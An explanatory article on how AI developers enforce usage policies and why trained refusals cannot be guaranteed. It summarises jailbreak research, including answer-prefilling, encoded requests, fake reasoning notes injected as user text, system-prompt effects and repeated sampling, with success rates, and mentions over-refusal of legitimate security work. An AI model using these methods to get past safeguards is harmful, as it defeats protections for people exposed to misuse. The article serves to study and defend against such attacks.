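# Enforcing usage restrictions on AI models: why trained refusals cannot be guaranteed, and how jailbreak effort and detection limit misuse

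## What is a usage restriction, and what can enforce it?

A usage restriction is a rule that forbids certain uses of an AI model. The companies that develop large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, set out these rules in a public policy or in a contract with a customer. The bans cover malware, weapons, fraud, covert surveillance and much else. To hold users to them, developers train the model to decline forbidden requests, run separate software that screens what goes in and comes out, watch accounts for signs of misuse, and cut off people who break the rules. Safeguards is the collective name for all of these measures. (The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* has a narrower definition, which takes in only technical measures.)

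Suppose a user asks Claude for a program that encrypts every file on a company's network so that he can demand payment for the key. Such a program is ransomware, and Anthropic, which develops Claude, forbids it. Several measures could prevent him from getting it or penalize him for asking.

### The policy and the contract

Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) form a contract between the company and the user that includes the usage policy, and anyone who opens the service accepts both before typing anything. The contract gives the company legal grounds to act later, and people who want to follow the rules can read what they are, but it does not itself block or punish anyone.

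The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has an effective date of 12 November 2026. It applies to individuals, businesses that build products on Claude, and those businesses' customers. Its fifteen categories of prohibited conduct apply to everyone and include attacks on critical infrastructure, weapons development, child sexual exploitation, disinformation, fraud, surveillance and the unauthorised compromise of computer systems. The policy also sets requirements for uses that are allowed but risky. For example, a company that uses Claude to screen job applicants must have a qualified person review Claude's recommendations and must tell applicants that AI was involved.

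Ransomware clearly falls under the heading on computer systems, but the same heading permits security research and tool development on systems that the user owns or has permission to test. A hired tester may legitimately ask for much of what an attacker asks for. The difference is whether the network's owner agreed, and the model has at most the user's claim that the owner did.

Business Today's *Anthropic tightens Claude AI rules on model abuse, elections, weapons and surveillance* lists the changes to Anthropic's usage rules. The weapons rules now explicitly cover guidance and control software and the arming of drones, and the surveillance rules forbid using Claude to recommend whom the police should investigate or charge. Anthropic loosened one rule by dropping its blanket ban on personalised voter targeting, though it still bans targeting that deceives. Developers can make such changes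 alone because the list of forbidden uses is usually in a policy document. Changing a negotiated contract, by contrast, requires both sides' consent, according to TechTarget's *Business vs. provider*.

### Refusal, and how training produces it

If the user ignores the policy, his request reaches the model, which may decline to comply. This behavior, which the model learns in training, is called a refusal.

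A language model writes its answer one word at a time (strictly, one token, which may be a piece of a word). At each step it computes a probability for every word in its vocabulary, given the request and whatever it has written so far, and the software draws the next word from that distribution. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the steps:

P(answer | request) = P(word 1 | request) × P(word 2 | request, word 1) × …

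As an invented example, after the ransomware request the model might assign a 97 per cent probability to openings that lead to a refusal, 1 per cent to openings that lead to compliance, and 2 per cent to others, such as a question about what the user wants. Because the model draws at random from these probabilities, the same request can get a different answer the next time.

Those probabilities come from two rounds of training. In the first, the developer trains the model to predict the next word across a very large amount of text. A model with only this training continues whatever text it is given, and the most likely continuation of a request for code may simply be code. The second round, post-training, shapes how the model behaves, including what it refuses. Clifford's overview for policymakers, *Preventing AI Misuse*, describes the two kinds of material used in post-training.

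Developers train a model to refuse forbidden requests using examples and ratings. For the examples, they pair requests with the answers they want, which for a forbidden request is a polite refusal. They then adjust the model's parameters, the numbers from which it computes its probabilities, in small steps that make the words of the desired answer more likely. For the ratings, the model writes its own answers, and people or another AI model score how appropriate each one is. Since nobody can score millions of answers by hand, developers commonly train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the scores, and adjust the original model towards answers that the reward model rates highly. After enough training, the model also refuses requests that were not in the training material, as long as they resemble ones that were.

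The training continues after a model's release. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a team that flags harmful outputs and works with the company's trainers on fixes, such as an updated reward model. It also describes cases where the model should not simply refuse. For conversations about self-harm, Anthropic worked with ThroughLine, an organisation for online crisis support, so that Claude would respond with care. On any topic, training a model too hard to refuse makes it refuse harmless requests as well.

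The trainers act months before the request, and the model refuses within seconds of it. The effect is preventive because the user gets no ransomware, at least on that attempt. But post-training only makes rule-breaking responses less likely. Clifford reports that OpenAI cut such responses by 82 per cent in GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, after six months of safety work, and that people got round the restrictions within 24 hours of release.

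They used jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what its safeguards exist to prevent. Early ones often presented the request as fiction or put it in another language. A narrow jailbreak works for only a few requests, so it might get our user his ransomware and fail on everything else. A universal jailbreak works for a wide range of forbidden requests, and whoever finds one can reuse it or pass it on. Researchers set different thresholds for calling a jailbreak "universal", so the claim is hard to judge without knowing which threshold was used. Attempting a jailbreak violates Anthropic's policy whatever the model outputs, unless the company has authorised the attempt beforehand.

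### Filters, monitoring and sanctions

The request also passes through a safety filter, which developers call a classifier, a separate system that checks what users ask and what the model answers. Anthropic's classifiers are versions of Claude, each set to detect a particular kind of violation during the conversation. A filter can block the answer or trigger a gentler measure, in which the company's software adds instructions telling the model how to handle the user. Both measures take effect during the conversation and are again meant to prevent misuse. Anthropic tells users that a block doesn't prove anything about them. Security professionals and biologists whose legitimate work is repeatedly blocked can apply for adjusted safeguards. The AI Security Institute counts this kind of vetted access as a safeguard, along with the rapid repair of newly discovered weaknesses.

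If the user gets past the filter too, monitoring may still catch him, though possibly only after he has his program. Monitoring means analysing use, as it happens or afterwards, to find accounts that break the rules. Anthropic uses software that summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries together, which can expose conduct that looks innocent one message at a time. Staff also compare an account's activity with typical patterns and follow the forums where misusers gather.

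A provider can sanction users who break its policy. Anthropic reserves the right to warn a user, or to throttle, limit, suspend or end their access, if it only suspects a violation. Under its *Usage Policies*, OpenAI may also withhold access, and users can appeal. A ban punishes past misuse and prevents more from the same account. It doesn't stop the user from opening another account, so Anthropic forbids banned users from doing so.

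When a business builds a product on Claude, Anthropic may not know who the end users are, so the business sometimes has to enforce the restrictions itself. Anthropic advises such businesses to consider requiring a sign-up, and to warn, throttle or suspend customers who repeatedly break the rules. The businesses can also send Anthropic a scrambled identifier for each user, so that Anthropic can trace a violation to one person without affecting the product's other customers.

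The last means of enforcement is the law. The terms are a contract, so a developer could in principle sue a user who breaches them, but referrals to the authorities are better documented. Anthropic commits to reporting any child sexual abuse material it detects, and its *Platform Security Web Archive* lists 421 reported items for the second half of 2024. Protos' *Anthropic bans users from bullying Claude*, an article hostile to the company, cites The Verge for a September 2026 case in which Anthropic passed a Florida woman's messages to the police. She faces up to 15 years in prison under a state law on written threats. In such cases, police and prosecutors act well after the conversation to punish the user, though an arrest may also prevent a planned crime.

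Most of this chain depends on the model running on the developer's computers. If the developer publishes the model's parameters, making it an open-weight model, anyone can download it and run it on their own computer. The licence still prohibits some uses and the model still refuses some requests, but the user can switch off the filters and no one monitors what they do. The refusals can be removed too. Clifford cites a study in which researchers undid the safety training of several of Meta's Llama models for under $200.

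### What developers forbid, and what they disclose

The broadest survey of these rules is *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024), a Stanford University study that is now a historical record. It collected the policies of 30 developers, 12 of which published the parameters of their main model, and found 127 distinct prohibited uses. No two developers prohibited exactly the same uses. Anthropic's policy named 69 of the 127, OpenAI's named 46, and that of the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi named six.

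| Prohibited use | Policies naming it (of 30) |
|---|---|
| Misinformation or disinformation | 26 |
| Harassment or abuse | 26 |
| Privacy violations | 21 |
| Discrimination | 21 |
| Harm to children, including sexual abuse material | 21 |
| Political content | 9 |
| Medical advice | 8 |
| Weapons | 7 |
| Surveillance | 7 |

More policies name disinformation than child abuse, which Klyman takes as a sign that some developers respond more to political and reputational risk than to harm. He may be right, but the gap could also come from how he counted. He counted a use only where a policy named it explicitly, and all 30 policies also ban illegal content. A developer could rely on that general ban to cover child abuse material but would still need a separate line for disinformation, much of which is legal. The low count for weapons may mislead for the same reason.

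Klyman found little information on how developers enforce their usage policies. An earlier web version of his *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* drew on a 2023 index of company transparency. In that index, three of ten leading developers disclosed how they enforced their policies, and two gave users any justification for enforcement actions. The index's May 2024 edition covered 14 developers, of which ten disclosed some high-level details of enforcement, eight said whether users could appeal, and seven said whether users got a reason. Google reported that it had never taken an enforcement action under its generative AI policy. Klyman concluded that nobody outside the companies could tell whether the policies limited dangerous uses, and he suspected that some firms published theirs as public relations.

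Anthropic has since reported that in the second half of 2024 it banned 1.1 million accounts, received about 36,000 appeals and reversed about 1,500 bans. These figures show that Anthropic enforces its rules, but not what share of misuse it catches, because they don't include an estimate of how many users broke the rules unnoticed.

Klyman also argued that companies will mostly comply with the policies because they fear lawsuits, while the average individual will behave much as before. People who break usage restrictions differ from one another in skill, money and what they stand to lose.

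### Four kinds of rule-breaker

Casual users ask for forbidden things directly, out of curiosity, anger or laziness, and may not know that a rule exists. A refusal often stops them, unless they find a ready-made jailbreak online and paste it in. Rules for this group have to leave room for ordinary bad behaviour. The 2026 revision of Anthropic's policy bans "sustained and needless" cruelty towards its models, and the company says it means only extreme cases. Tom's Guide's *Claude is cracking down on abusive users* reports a survey of more than 8 million messages in which a third of American chatbot users had sworn at or insulted a chatbot within a year. The users had volunteered for the panel, so the share is only a rough guide, but a stricter rule would plainly have caught many people.

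A skilled individual working alone treats the refusal as a technical problem. He knows how these systems behave, can spend days looking for a new jailbreak, and risks losing an account or two. Some people in this group are researchers who mean no harm but break the same rules when they probe models for weaknesses. Klyman cites a finding that none of seven major developers gave such researchers a comprehensive exemption. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking developers for restraint.

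Organised groups, such as criminal gangs and the operators of influence campaigns, also have money and staff. They can spread a task over many accounts so that no single conversation reveals it, and they can absorb the loss of a banned account. Much of the section on platform abuse in Anthropic's policy seems to describe their methods, such as coordinating activity across accounts, automating sign-ups, paying with stolen cards and reselling access. Refusals matter less against these groups than the developer's ability to link their accounts.

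When a company or government department signs a contract, the developer knows whom it is dealing with, and a large customer can negotiate the rules in advance. Klyman noted that weapons manufacturers might negotiate private terms at odds with a developer's public policy, and that OpenAI reportedly deleted its ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024 to allow partnerships with armed forces. Anthropic's policy provides for contracts that tailor the restrictions to a government customer's mission and legal authorities, if the company judges the remaining safeguards adequate. If the two sides cannot agree, the developer's heaviest sanction is to stop selling, which also loses the developer a customer. TechTarget reported that in early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or for developing autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon demanded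 unrestricted use for defence operations. The partnership ended, and the Pentagon turned to more accommodating suppliers, including OpenAI.

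## Why can training not guarantee that a model refuses?

An office file server checks a list of permissions whenever someone requests a document. If only the accounts department may open the payroll folder, a request from anyone else fails however it is worded, because the server only compares the requester's account with the list. An engineer can read this rule in the server's code, and if a bug lets the wrong person in, she can find the faulty line and correct it.

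When a language model such as Claude declines to write ransomware, the refusal comes from the same calculation of word probabilities as every other answer, not from a line of code that forbids ransomware. The user's wording is part of that calculation, so rewording the request can change the result.

Developers can train a model on only a tiny fraction of the texts that users could type. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ different texts of just 20 tokens. Most are gibberish, but there are still too many meaningful ones to test. Developers can test a sample instead. If the model refuses all of 10,000 forbidden requests drawn at random from some source, they can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate for that source is below about 0.03 per cent. But this figure holds only for requests drawn in the same way, and someone looking for a jailbreak deliberately searches for requests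 that the developers didn't think of.

A developer therefore can't rule out gaps. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called the reasons for them "insufficiently understood", though researchers have several partial, overlapping explanations.

### Competing aims and narrow coverage

In the best-known explanation, *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) argues that the aims of a model's training can conflict. Developers train the model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These aims agree for most requests, but an attacker can write one in which a refusal would break a harmless-looking instruction or be a very implausible continuation. Training has made both unlikely, so the model may produce the forbidden answer because it is more probable than a refusal.

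The conflict is part of the formula that developers use when they train on ratings. In simplified form, they adjust the model to maximise

average reward − λ × (distance from the original model)

The distance measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones, and λ sets how strongly the formula penalizes that movement. The penalty helps to preserve what the model learned in its first training, but it also counts against any change that makes the model safer. Wei and colleagues conclude that a larger model trained with the same formula would have the same conflict.

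To test the idea, the researchers changed single details of attacks. One attack steered how GPT-4 began its answer, and the model answered 22 per cent of 32 forbidden requests. When the opening was a neutral greeting instead, the figure fell to 6 per cent. Another attack restricted the answer's wording to rule out the usual refusals. It worked on 25 per cent of the requests, but on none when the researchers reversed the restrictions.

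The researchers' other explanation is that safety training covers fewer kinds of input than the model understands. A model's initial training includes rare languages, technical formats and text encodings, but its safety training probably consists mostly of ordinary requests. The model may therefore understand a forbidden request in an unusual form without having learned to refuse it. GPT-4 answered 34 per cent of the requests when the researchers put them into one such encoding. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a less capable model, mostly failed to understand the same messages, so GPT-4's greater capability made it more vulnerable to this method. As models learn to read more kinds of input, safety training has more to cover.

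Wei and colleagues tried 30 jailbreak methods on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, using 32 requests from red-team material that the developers had used to inform their own safety training. Asked directly, GPT-4 answered 3 per cent of the requests and Claude none. But for every request, at least one method worked on each model. On 317 further requests, the three best methods together got answers to 96 per cent from GPT-4 and 99 per cent from Claude. The researchers counted any on-topic answer, accurate or not, so these figures measure failed refusals, not how useful the answers were to a criminal.

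Claude's results also show that training against one kind of attack can leave a model vulnerable to others. Anthropic had apparently trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role play. Every role-play attack failed on it, and it even refused a harmless question posed in the same style, but other kinds of attack still worked.

These models are now more than three years old, and Wei and colleagues could confirm their explanations only indirectly because the companies kept the models' internals secret. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (Shida, Imai and Kansa, 2026) reports a small retest with 70 requests on OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b. Combining techniques that mostly failed alone raised attack success from 14 to 71 per cent.

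A dispute in June 2026 showed that people can also disagree about which requests a model should refuse. The US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, apparently because it had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) collected statements about the dispute on his weblog, including an account by Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read the government's report. She said that Fable 5 had refused to review flawed code for security problems but complied when the testers asked it to fix the code. The testers, she said, then turned its output by hand into scripts that tested the repairs. She thought the model was doing what defenders need, and argued that Anthropic couldn't remove the ability without making the model worse at repairing software. Willison also quotes Axios, which said that a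 model that can't be jailbroken would be one way to settle the dispute, but that perfect resistance "may be impossible".

### Refusals that depend on the first few words

Safety training can also change too little of the answer. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi et al., 2024) calls safety training shallow if it mainly changes the probabilities of the first few words. Making a model without safety training more likely to open its answers with a refusal was enough to make it look about as safe in tests as a model with the full training.

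This works because each word a model writes depends on the words before it. After an opening such as "I'm sorry, but I can't", almost any model will go on to refuse, because ordinary text usually continues that way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an untrained model begins with a refusal for 10 per cent of forbidden requests and that it continues any answer the way it began 99 per cent of the time. Suppose also that training raises the 10 per cent to 99.9 per cent and changes nothing else. The model now refuses about 99 per cent of forbidden requests and passes its safety tests. But if something makes it begin an answer by complying, it still continues to comply 99 per cent of the time, as it did before training.

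Training tends to produce this result because changing a few words is enough to earn the reward. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) traces the problem to these models' tendency to stay consistent with what they have already written, and suggests that this tendency creates weaknesses beyond the opening words. The paper proposes training models to recover at any point in an answer. Shallow training is also a problem for developers of open-weight models, because later retraining can easily undo it.

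Some evidence suggests that the problem outlasted the models of 2024. In its 2025 report on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, quoted by Willison, Anthropic found that attacks that supply the start of a harmful answer were "sometimes effective". Users of Anthropic's chat service couldn't use these attacks, but developers with direct access to the model could. *ShallowDefend* (2026), a paper from October, describes the safety training of current models as shallow.

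*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) reviews studies which found that refusals also depend on small parts of a model's internals. One team traced refusals in Meta's Llama models to 50 attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another. Another attributed more than 90 per cent of the causal effect on safety to as few as 5 per cent of a model's neurons, and a third got past the safeguards through a single neuron. Interfering with such components directly requires access to the model's parameters, so for a customer who can only send requests to a company's server, these findings matter less than the ones about wording.

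### Text that sounds like the model's own reasoning

A chatbot's software joins several kinds of text into one sequence: the developer's standing instructions, the user's messages, web pages that the model has fetched, and the notes that many newer models write while reasoning. Markers in the sequence show where each piece came from. Developers train models to give the pieces different authority, so that a model can, for example, use information from a web page without following instructions in it.

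Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether models tell the pieces apart by their markers in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. They had another model write false reasoning notes that imitated the target model's own and gave reasons to comply, then put these notes in the user's message. They tried this with 313 forbidden requests on six OpenAI models from 2025. Without the notes, the models answered at most 4 per cent of forbidden requests, whether asked directly or under standard jailbreaks (the jailbreak figures are OpenAI's own). With the notes, o4-mini and two gpt-oss models answered more than 80 per cent, and the three GPT-5 models answered between 17 and 52 per cent.

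The style of the notes mattered far more than the quality of their argument. Notes with an absurd justification, such as the colour of the user's shirt, worked 60 per cent of the time, almost as often as notes with a plausible one, which worked 63 per cent of the time. Rephrasing the notes so that they made the same argument but no longer sounded like the model's reasoning cut attack success from 61 to 10 per cent.

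Ye and colleagues built a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. They trained it on the same passages of web text with different markers, so that it could learn only the effect of the markers. They then applied it to a conversation that included a model's reasoning. The probe classed this reasoning as reasoning with an average probability of 85 per cent when the markers were correct, 83 per cent when there were no markers, and 85 per cent when the markers wrongly assigned everything to the user. In this test, the style of the text affected the probe's reading more than the markers did. Across 626 attacks, the probe's reading before the model began writing also predicted whether the attack would succeed. Attacks in the group with the lowest readings succeeded 9 per cent of the time, and those in the group with the highest readings succeeded 90 per cent of the time.

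This helps explain why fixing known attacks doesn't guarantee refusal. A model can learn to refuse a certain kind of message because it usually comes from an attacker, without getting any better at telling who wrote a message. An attacker then only needs to phrase the next message differently. Ye and colleagues add that a model trained to distrust anything that resembles reasoning would also have to distrust its own, which would make it less useful. Their evidence for the mechanism comes from four open-weight models of moderate size. For GPT-5 they could measure only the answers, which show the same weakness in a milder form.

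### The same attack under different instructions

Businesses that build on a model usually give it standing instructions, called a system prompt, such as to act as a tutor or a sales assistant. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether these instructions affect refusals even when they are unrelated to safety. They ran three published attacks on seven open-weight models, changing only the system prompt. Five of the prompts described personalities, such as agreeable or conscientious.

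In the most striking case, the conscientious personality raised the success rate of an attack on the smaller of two Llama 2 models from 2 per cent of 50 requests under the default setting to 58 per cent. Personalities can also make attacks less successful, as when the success rate of a different attack on Llama 3.1 fell from 54 to 2 per cent. At least one personality made the attack more successful in 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack, but no personality was safe or unsafe in every combination. Ordinary job descriptions that people had shared online had similar effects. On the larger Llama 2 model, they changed the success rate from the default 14 per cent to between 4 and 64 per cent.

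Direct requests without a jailbreak failed in every setting, so changing the system prompt alone did not defeat the refusals. The headline number may also not hold for other models or requests. The seven models date from 2023 and 2024, and on two other sets of requests the same attack never succeeded against the smaller Llama 2 model under any of the six settings. Park and colleagues judged the answers to those sets with a cruder method that tends to overcount successes, so the zeros are hard to dismiss. The attack's success rate against the larger Llama 2 model did vary between settings on both sets, from 7 to 50 per cent on one of them. The sensitivity to the system prompt therefore looks real, but its size depends heavily on the model and the requests, and whether the leading models of 2026 share it remains to be tested. A score from the default setting is weak evidence about a model that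 thousands of businesses run with their own instructions.

### A theorem about what training leaves behind

Repairing each of these weaknesses in turn may not be enough to guarantee refusal. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) proved in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that, under certain assumptions, training cannot guarantee refusal if it only makes bad behaviour rarer.

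They begin by giving every sentence a score between −1 (very bad) and +1 (very good) for some behaviour. They then treat the model as a mixture of two sources of text, one badly behaved and one well behaved:

P = α · P₋ + (1 − α) · P₊

Here P is the probability that the model gives to a text, P₋ and P₊ are the probabilities under the bad and the good source, and α is the weight of the bad source before anyone has typed a prompt. The picture has some basis in how models learn, since their training text comes from many sources, some of them vicious. The theorem needs three assumptions:

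- The weight α is greater than zero.
- The bad source stays bad. Whatever the prompt, its sentences have an average score of γ or lower, where γ is a negative number.
- The two sources stay distinguishable. In text drawn from the bad source, each further sentence adds on average more than a fixed amount β to the logarithm of P₋/P₊.

The proof then follows how a prompt changes the weights. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the model continues like the bad source after a prompt s are

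odds after s = α/(1 − α) × P₋(s)/P₊(s)

A prompt that is much more typical of the bad source than of the good one therefore shifts the model towards the bad source. To find such a prompt, Wolf and colleagues draw n sentences from the bad source itself. By the third assumption, the logarithm of the ratio is on average greater than βn, so at least one prompt of that length must make the ratio at least e^(βn). This number grows exponentially with n, while α stays fixed. However small α is, a long enough prompt will outweigh it, and the model will then behave almost exactly like the bad source. To bring the average score below γ + ε, for any small ε, a prompt of this many sentences is enough:

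n = (1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

Wolf and colleagues estimated log 1/α at 18 to 30 and β at 5 to 20 for models of the Llama family. If the values are 20 and 10 respectively, the odds of bad behaviour start at about one in 485 million, and each sentence of the prompt multiplies them by about 22,000. The odds are even after two sentences and about 22,000 to one after three. If the developer made the bad source a thousand times rarer, the attacker would need less than one extra sentence to compensate.

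Some common precautions force an attacker to use a longer prompt but don't rule out an attack. If the developer adds standing instructions to behave well, the attacker's prompt has to grow roughly in proportion to their length. In a conversation, the model's own refusals also push it toward good behavior, so the attacker has to add enough text to outweigh them. If the developer's software generates several answers and picks the best behaved, the required prompt length grows only with the logarithm of the number of answers.

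Could training bring α down to exactly zero? The usual formula for training on ratings, with its penalty for moving away from the original model, gives a reason to doubt it. Its ideal solution is

new probability = original probability × e^(reward/λ) ÷ a constant

An exponential is never zero, so an answer that was possible before training remains possible after it, though a very low reward can make it extremely rare. Real training only approximates this solution, but nothing in the formula pushes the answer's probability to zero.

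Still, the theorem assumes more than a small probability for every forbidden answer. It requires a bad source that stays bad and distinguishable however long the prompt gets, and Wolf and colleagues leave open how well real models fit that description. Their result also covers only the next sentence, and a model that produces one forbidden sentence has not necessarily produced a working program.

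Above all, the theorem does not show how hard a working prompt is to find. Its formula gives the length of the prompt, but not how many prompts someone has to try before finding one that works. In the proof, the prompt comes from the bad source, and no user can draw text from that source directly. In their experiments, Wolf and colleagues worked around this by training a copy of Llama 2 to behave badly and using its text as prompts for the original, which lost its good behaviour within a few sentences. This was possible because Meta publishes the model's parameters, and the behaviours they tested were agreeableness and hostility to immigration, which are very different from helping with weapons or malware. For a model that runs only on a company's servers, behind filters that check each request, attack tests are the only way to measure how hard such a prompt is to find.

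### How much better training helps

Training can be very useful even though it cannot guarantee refusal. In the tests by Ye and colleagues and by Park and colleagues, models refused all or nearly all forbidden requests that came without a jailbreak, which is how casual users ask. Developers have since tried to make refusals more resistant to attack, mainly in two ways.

One approach is to train the model to reason about the policy before it answers. In OpenAI's version, called deliberative alignment, the model learns the written rules and works out in its reasoning whether a request breaks them, so the decision no longer depends on the first words of the answer. *ShallowDefend* tests a related design, in which the model first writes an assessment and a decision. It compares this model, word by word, with a version that lacked the training. The two differed throughout the assessment, most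 strongly near the decision, and the difference faded after that. The safety training therefore affects a longer stretch of text, but it does little to correct a wrong decision once the model has made it.

*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) compared a small reasoning model with two versions that had received extra safety training. The training improved results in the easiest case, where the text stated the harmful aim openly, and both versions handled every such test safely. They were less reliable when they had to piece the aim together from scattered fragments. The paper also warns that stronger safety training may make a model refuse more harmless requests.

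Reasoning also creates new ways for refusals to fail. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) examined several reasoning models with partial safety training and found that their tendency to refuse persisted through the early reasoning, then dropped sharply just before the answer. The false notes in the experiments by Ye and colleagues also depend on reasoning, because they work when a model acts on the conclusions of its own notes.

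The other approach lets the model give a safe partial answer instead of choosing between a full answer and a refusal. OpenAI introduced this approach, called safe completions, with GPT-5 in 2025. Trainers reward the model for being as useful as the policy allows, and they judge its answer instead of the intention behind the request. Someone who asks for ransomware might get an explanation of how companies protect their backups, but no code. This eases the conflict between helpfulness and safety, because the model can earn some reward for helping without breaking the rules. It also suits requests that a hired tester and a criminal might word identically, since the model doesn't have to guess which of them is asking.

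The GPT-5 models resisted the false reasoning notes better than the other OpenAI models in the same test, answering 17 to 52 per cent of the requests while the others answered more than 80 per cent. Safe completions may explain part of the difference, but the models also differ in other ways, and the test can't separate the causes. The attackers made little effort, sending one automatically written message per request and never revising it, yet even the most resistant of the three GPT-5 models answered about 53 of the 313 requests.

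## What difference does it make that the model's answers vary?

Ye and colleagues sent each message to the GPT-5 models only once, but an attacker can try again. The models' answers are drawn at random, and training leaves some probability of a forbidden answer, so a request that fails once may succeed on the next attempt.

Let p be the probability that a request slips through on one try. The model then refuses it with probability 1 − p. If the tries are independent, the model refuses n times in a row with probability (1 − p)^n, and the chance of at least one failure is

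1 − (1 − p)^n

If each try independently has a 0.1 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 10 per cent after 100 tries, 63 per cent after 1,000 and 99 per cent after 5,000. Someone who wants one working program needs only one success, though the developer may notice the repeated attempts and end their access first.

The tries can also come from many people. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a service that handles a million requests a day. If each request has a one-in-a-million chance of getting a harmful answer, the service produces one such answer a day on average.

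They also measured the effect of repetition on five fairly small open-weight models, using 313 forbidden requests without any jailbreak. They had each model choose the most likely word at every step, which gives a single answer per request. Then they randomly sampled 10,000 answers to each request and counted the requests that got at least one harmful answer.

| Model | Requests answered when the model chose the likeliest words | Requests answered at least once in 10,000 random tries |
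|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Another AI model judged the answers, and over so many tries even rare mistakes add up. If the judge wrongly labelled one refusal in 10,000 as harmful, it would count 63 per cent of the requests as answered even for a model that always refused. Its error rate must have been lower on Olmo 3, where it found harmful answers to only 18 per cent of the requests, but some of the other figures may be too high.

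### Why an average failure rate misleads

Suppose two models each answer 0.1 per cent of attempts, on average, across the same 1,000 forbidden requests. The first has a 0.1 per cent chance of answering each request on each attempt. The second always answers one request and never answers the other 999. If someone tries every request 1,000 times, the first model will answer about 632 of them at least once, and the second will answer one. But anyone who wants the answer to that one request will get it from the second model on the first try.

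Real models fall between these extremes. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how well the repetition formula works when failure rates differ. They ran three automated jailbreak methods on GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.1 8B with 159 forbidden requests. They used 100 tries per request to predict what share of the requests would succeed at least once in 1,000 tries.

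Applying the formula to each request's measured success rate gave predictions that were off by 12 percentage points on average, nearly always too low. The errors come from requests that never succeeded in the first 100 tries. Their measured rate is zero, so the formula predicts they will never succeed. But a request with a true success rate of 0.5 per cent has a 61 per cent chance of failing 100 times in a row, and a 99 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 tries.

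Feng and colleagues got the error down to 1.7 points by estimating how the failure rates are spread across requests. For large numbers of tries, their model gives

share still refused after N tries = share still refused after n tries × (n/N)^α

The exponent α is small when many requests have failure rates close to zero. Suppose α is 0.4 and the model still refuses 40 per cent of the requests after 100 tries. After 1,000 tries it will still refuse about 16 per cent. If every request had the same failure rate, it would refuse only 0.01 per cent. So repetition keeps working, but with diminishing returns, because the remaining requests are the ones the model refuses most reliably.

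The failure rate also depends on the wording. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok 3, rephrase 309 of their requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the model being tested. For a request about how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender, they estimated that Llama 3.1 8B would give a harmful answer about once in 7 million tries with the original wording and about once in 700 with the worst of the 25 rewordings. A typical rewording would change the rate less, but a developer who tested only the original would not have known about the higher rate.

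### What a test without failures can establish

If a model's true failure rate is p, it refuses all of 3,000 independently drawn requests with probability (1 − p)^3000. This probability drops below 5 per cent once p exceeds about 0.1 per cent, so at 95 per cent confidence, 3,000 tests without a failure still allow about 1,000 failures in a million similar requests. The same formula gives the previous section's limit of 0.03 per cent after 10,000 refusals.

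As a rule of thumb, if no test fails, the upper limit on the failure rate is three divided by the number of tests. To bring that limit down to one in a million, the developer would need three million tests without a failure. The true rate may be far below the limit, but the tests can't show that.

The calculation assumes that the tests are independent. Sending 30 requests 100 times each also makes 3,000 tests, but it reveals little about how the model would answer a thirty-first request. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives an example in which one prompt in a hundred million makes a model likely to comply. A test with a million prompts would probably contain none of these, while ten billion prompts from users would contain about a hundred.

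Many safety tests send each request only once. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) examined what this misses by sending 876 forbidden requests to four open-weight models, five times at each of four levels of randomness. The possible results were a refusal, a partial answer and a full answer. Depending on the model, between 18 and 28 per cent of the requests did not get the same result all 20 times. Much of the variation was between refusals and partial answers. When Larsen counted partial answers as refusals, the average share of inconsistent requests across the models fell from 25 to 11 per cent. Requests involving copyright were the least stable, perhaps because it is less clear how a model should respond to them.

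For Llama 3.1 8B, a single test agreed with the majority of the 20 results for 92.5 per cent of the requests. However, the majority result is the wrong measure for misuse. If a model refuses a request 19 times and answers it once, the majority result is a refusal, even though a user who kept trying would get an answer.

### Forecasting failures that testing hasn't found

Developers can't test billions of prompts, so in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tried to predict the worst failures from near misses. A refusal looks the same whether the chance of a forbidden answer was one in a hundred or one in a billion, so they measured that chance for each test request instead of just recording whether the model refused.

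They took the ten requests with the highest probabilities and converted each probability p into a score, −log(−log p). When they plotted these scores against the logarithm of the share of requests that score higher, the points often lay close to a straight line. Extending the line gives a forecast for rarer requests. Along this line, each tenfold increase in the number of requests divides the logarithm of the highest probability by the same factor.

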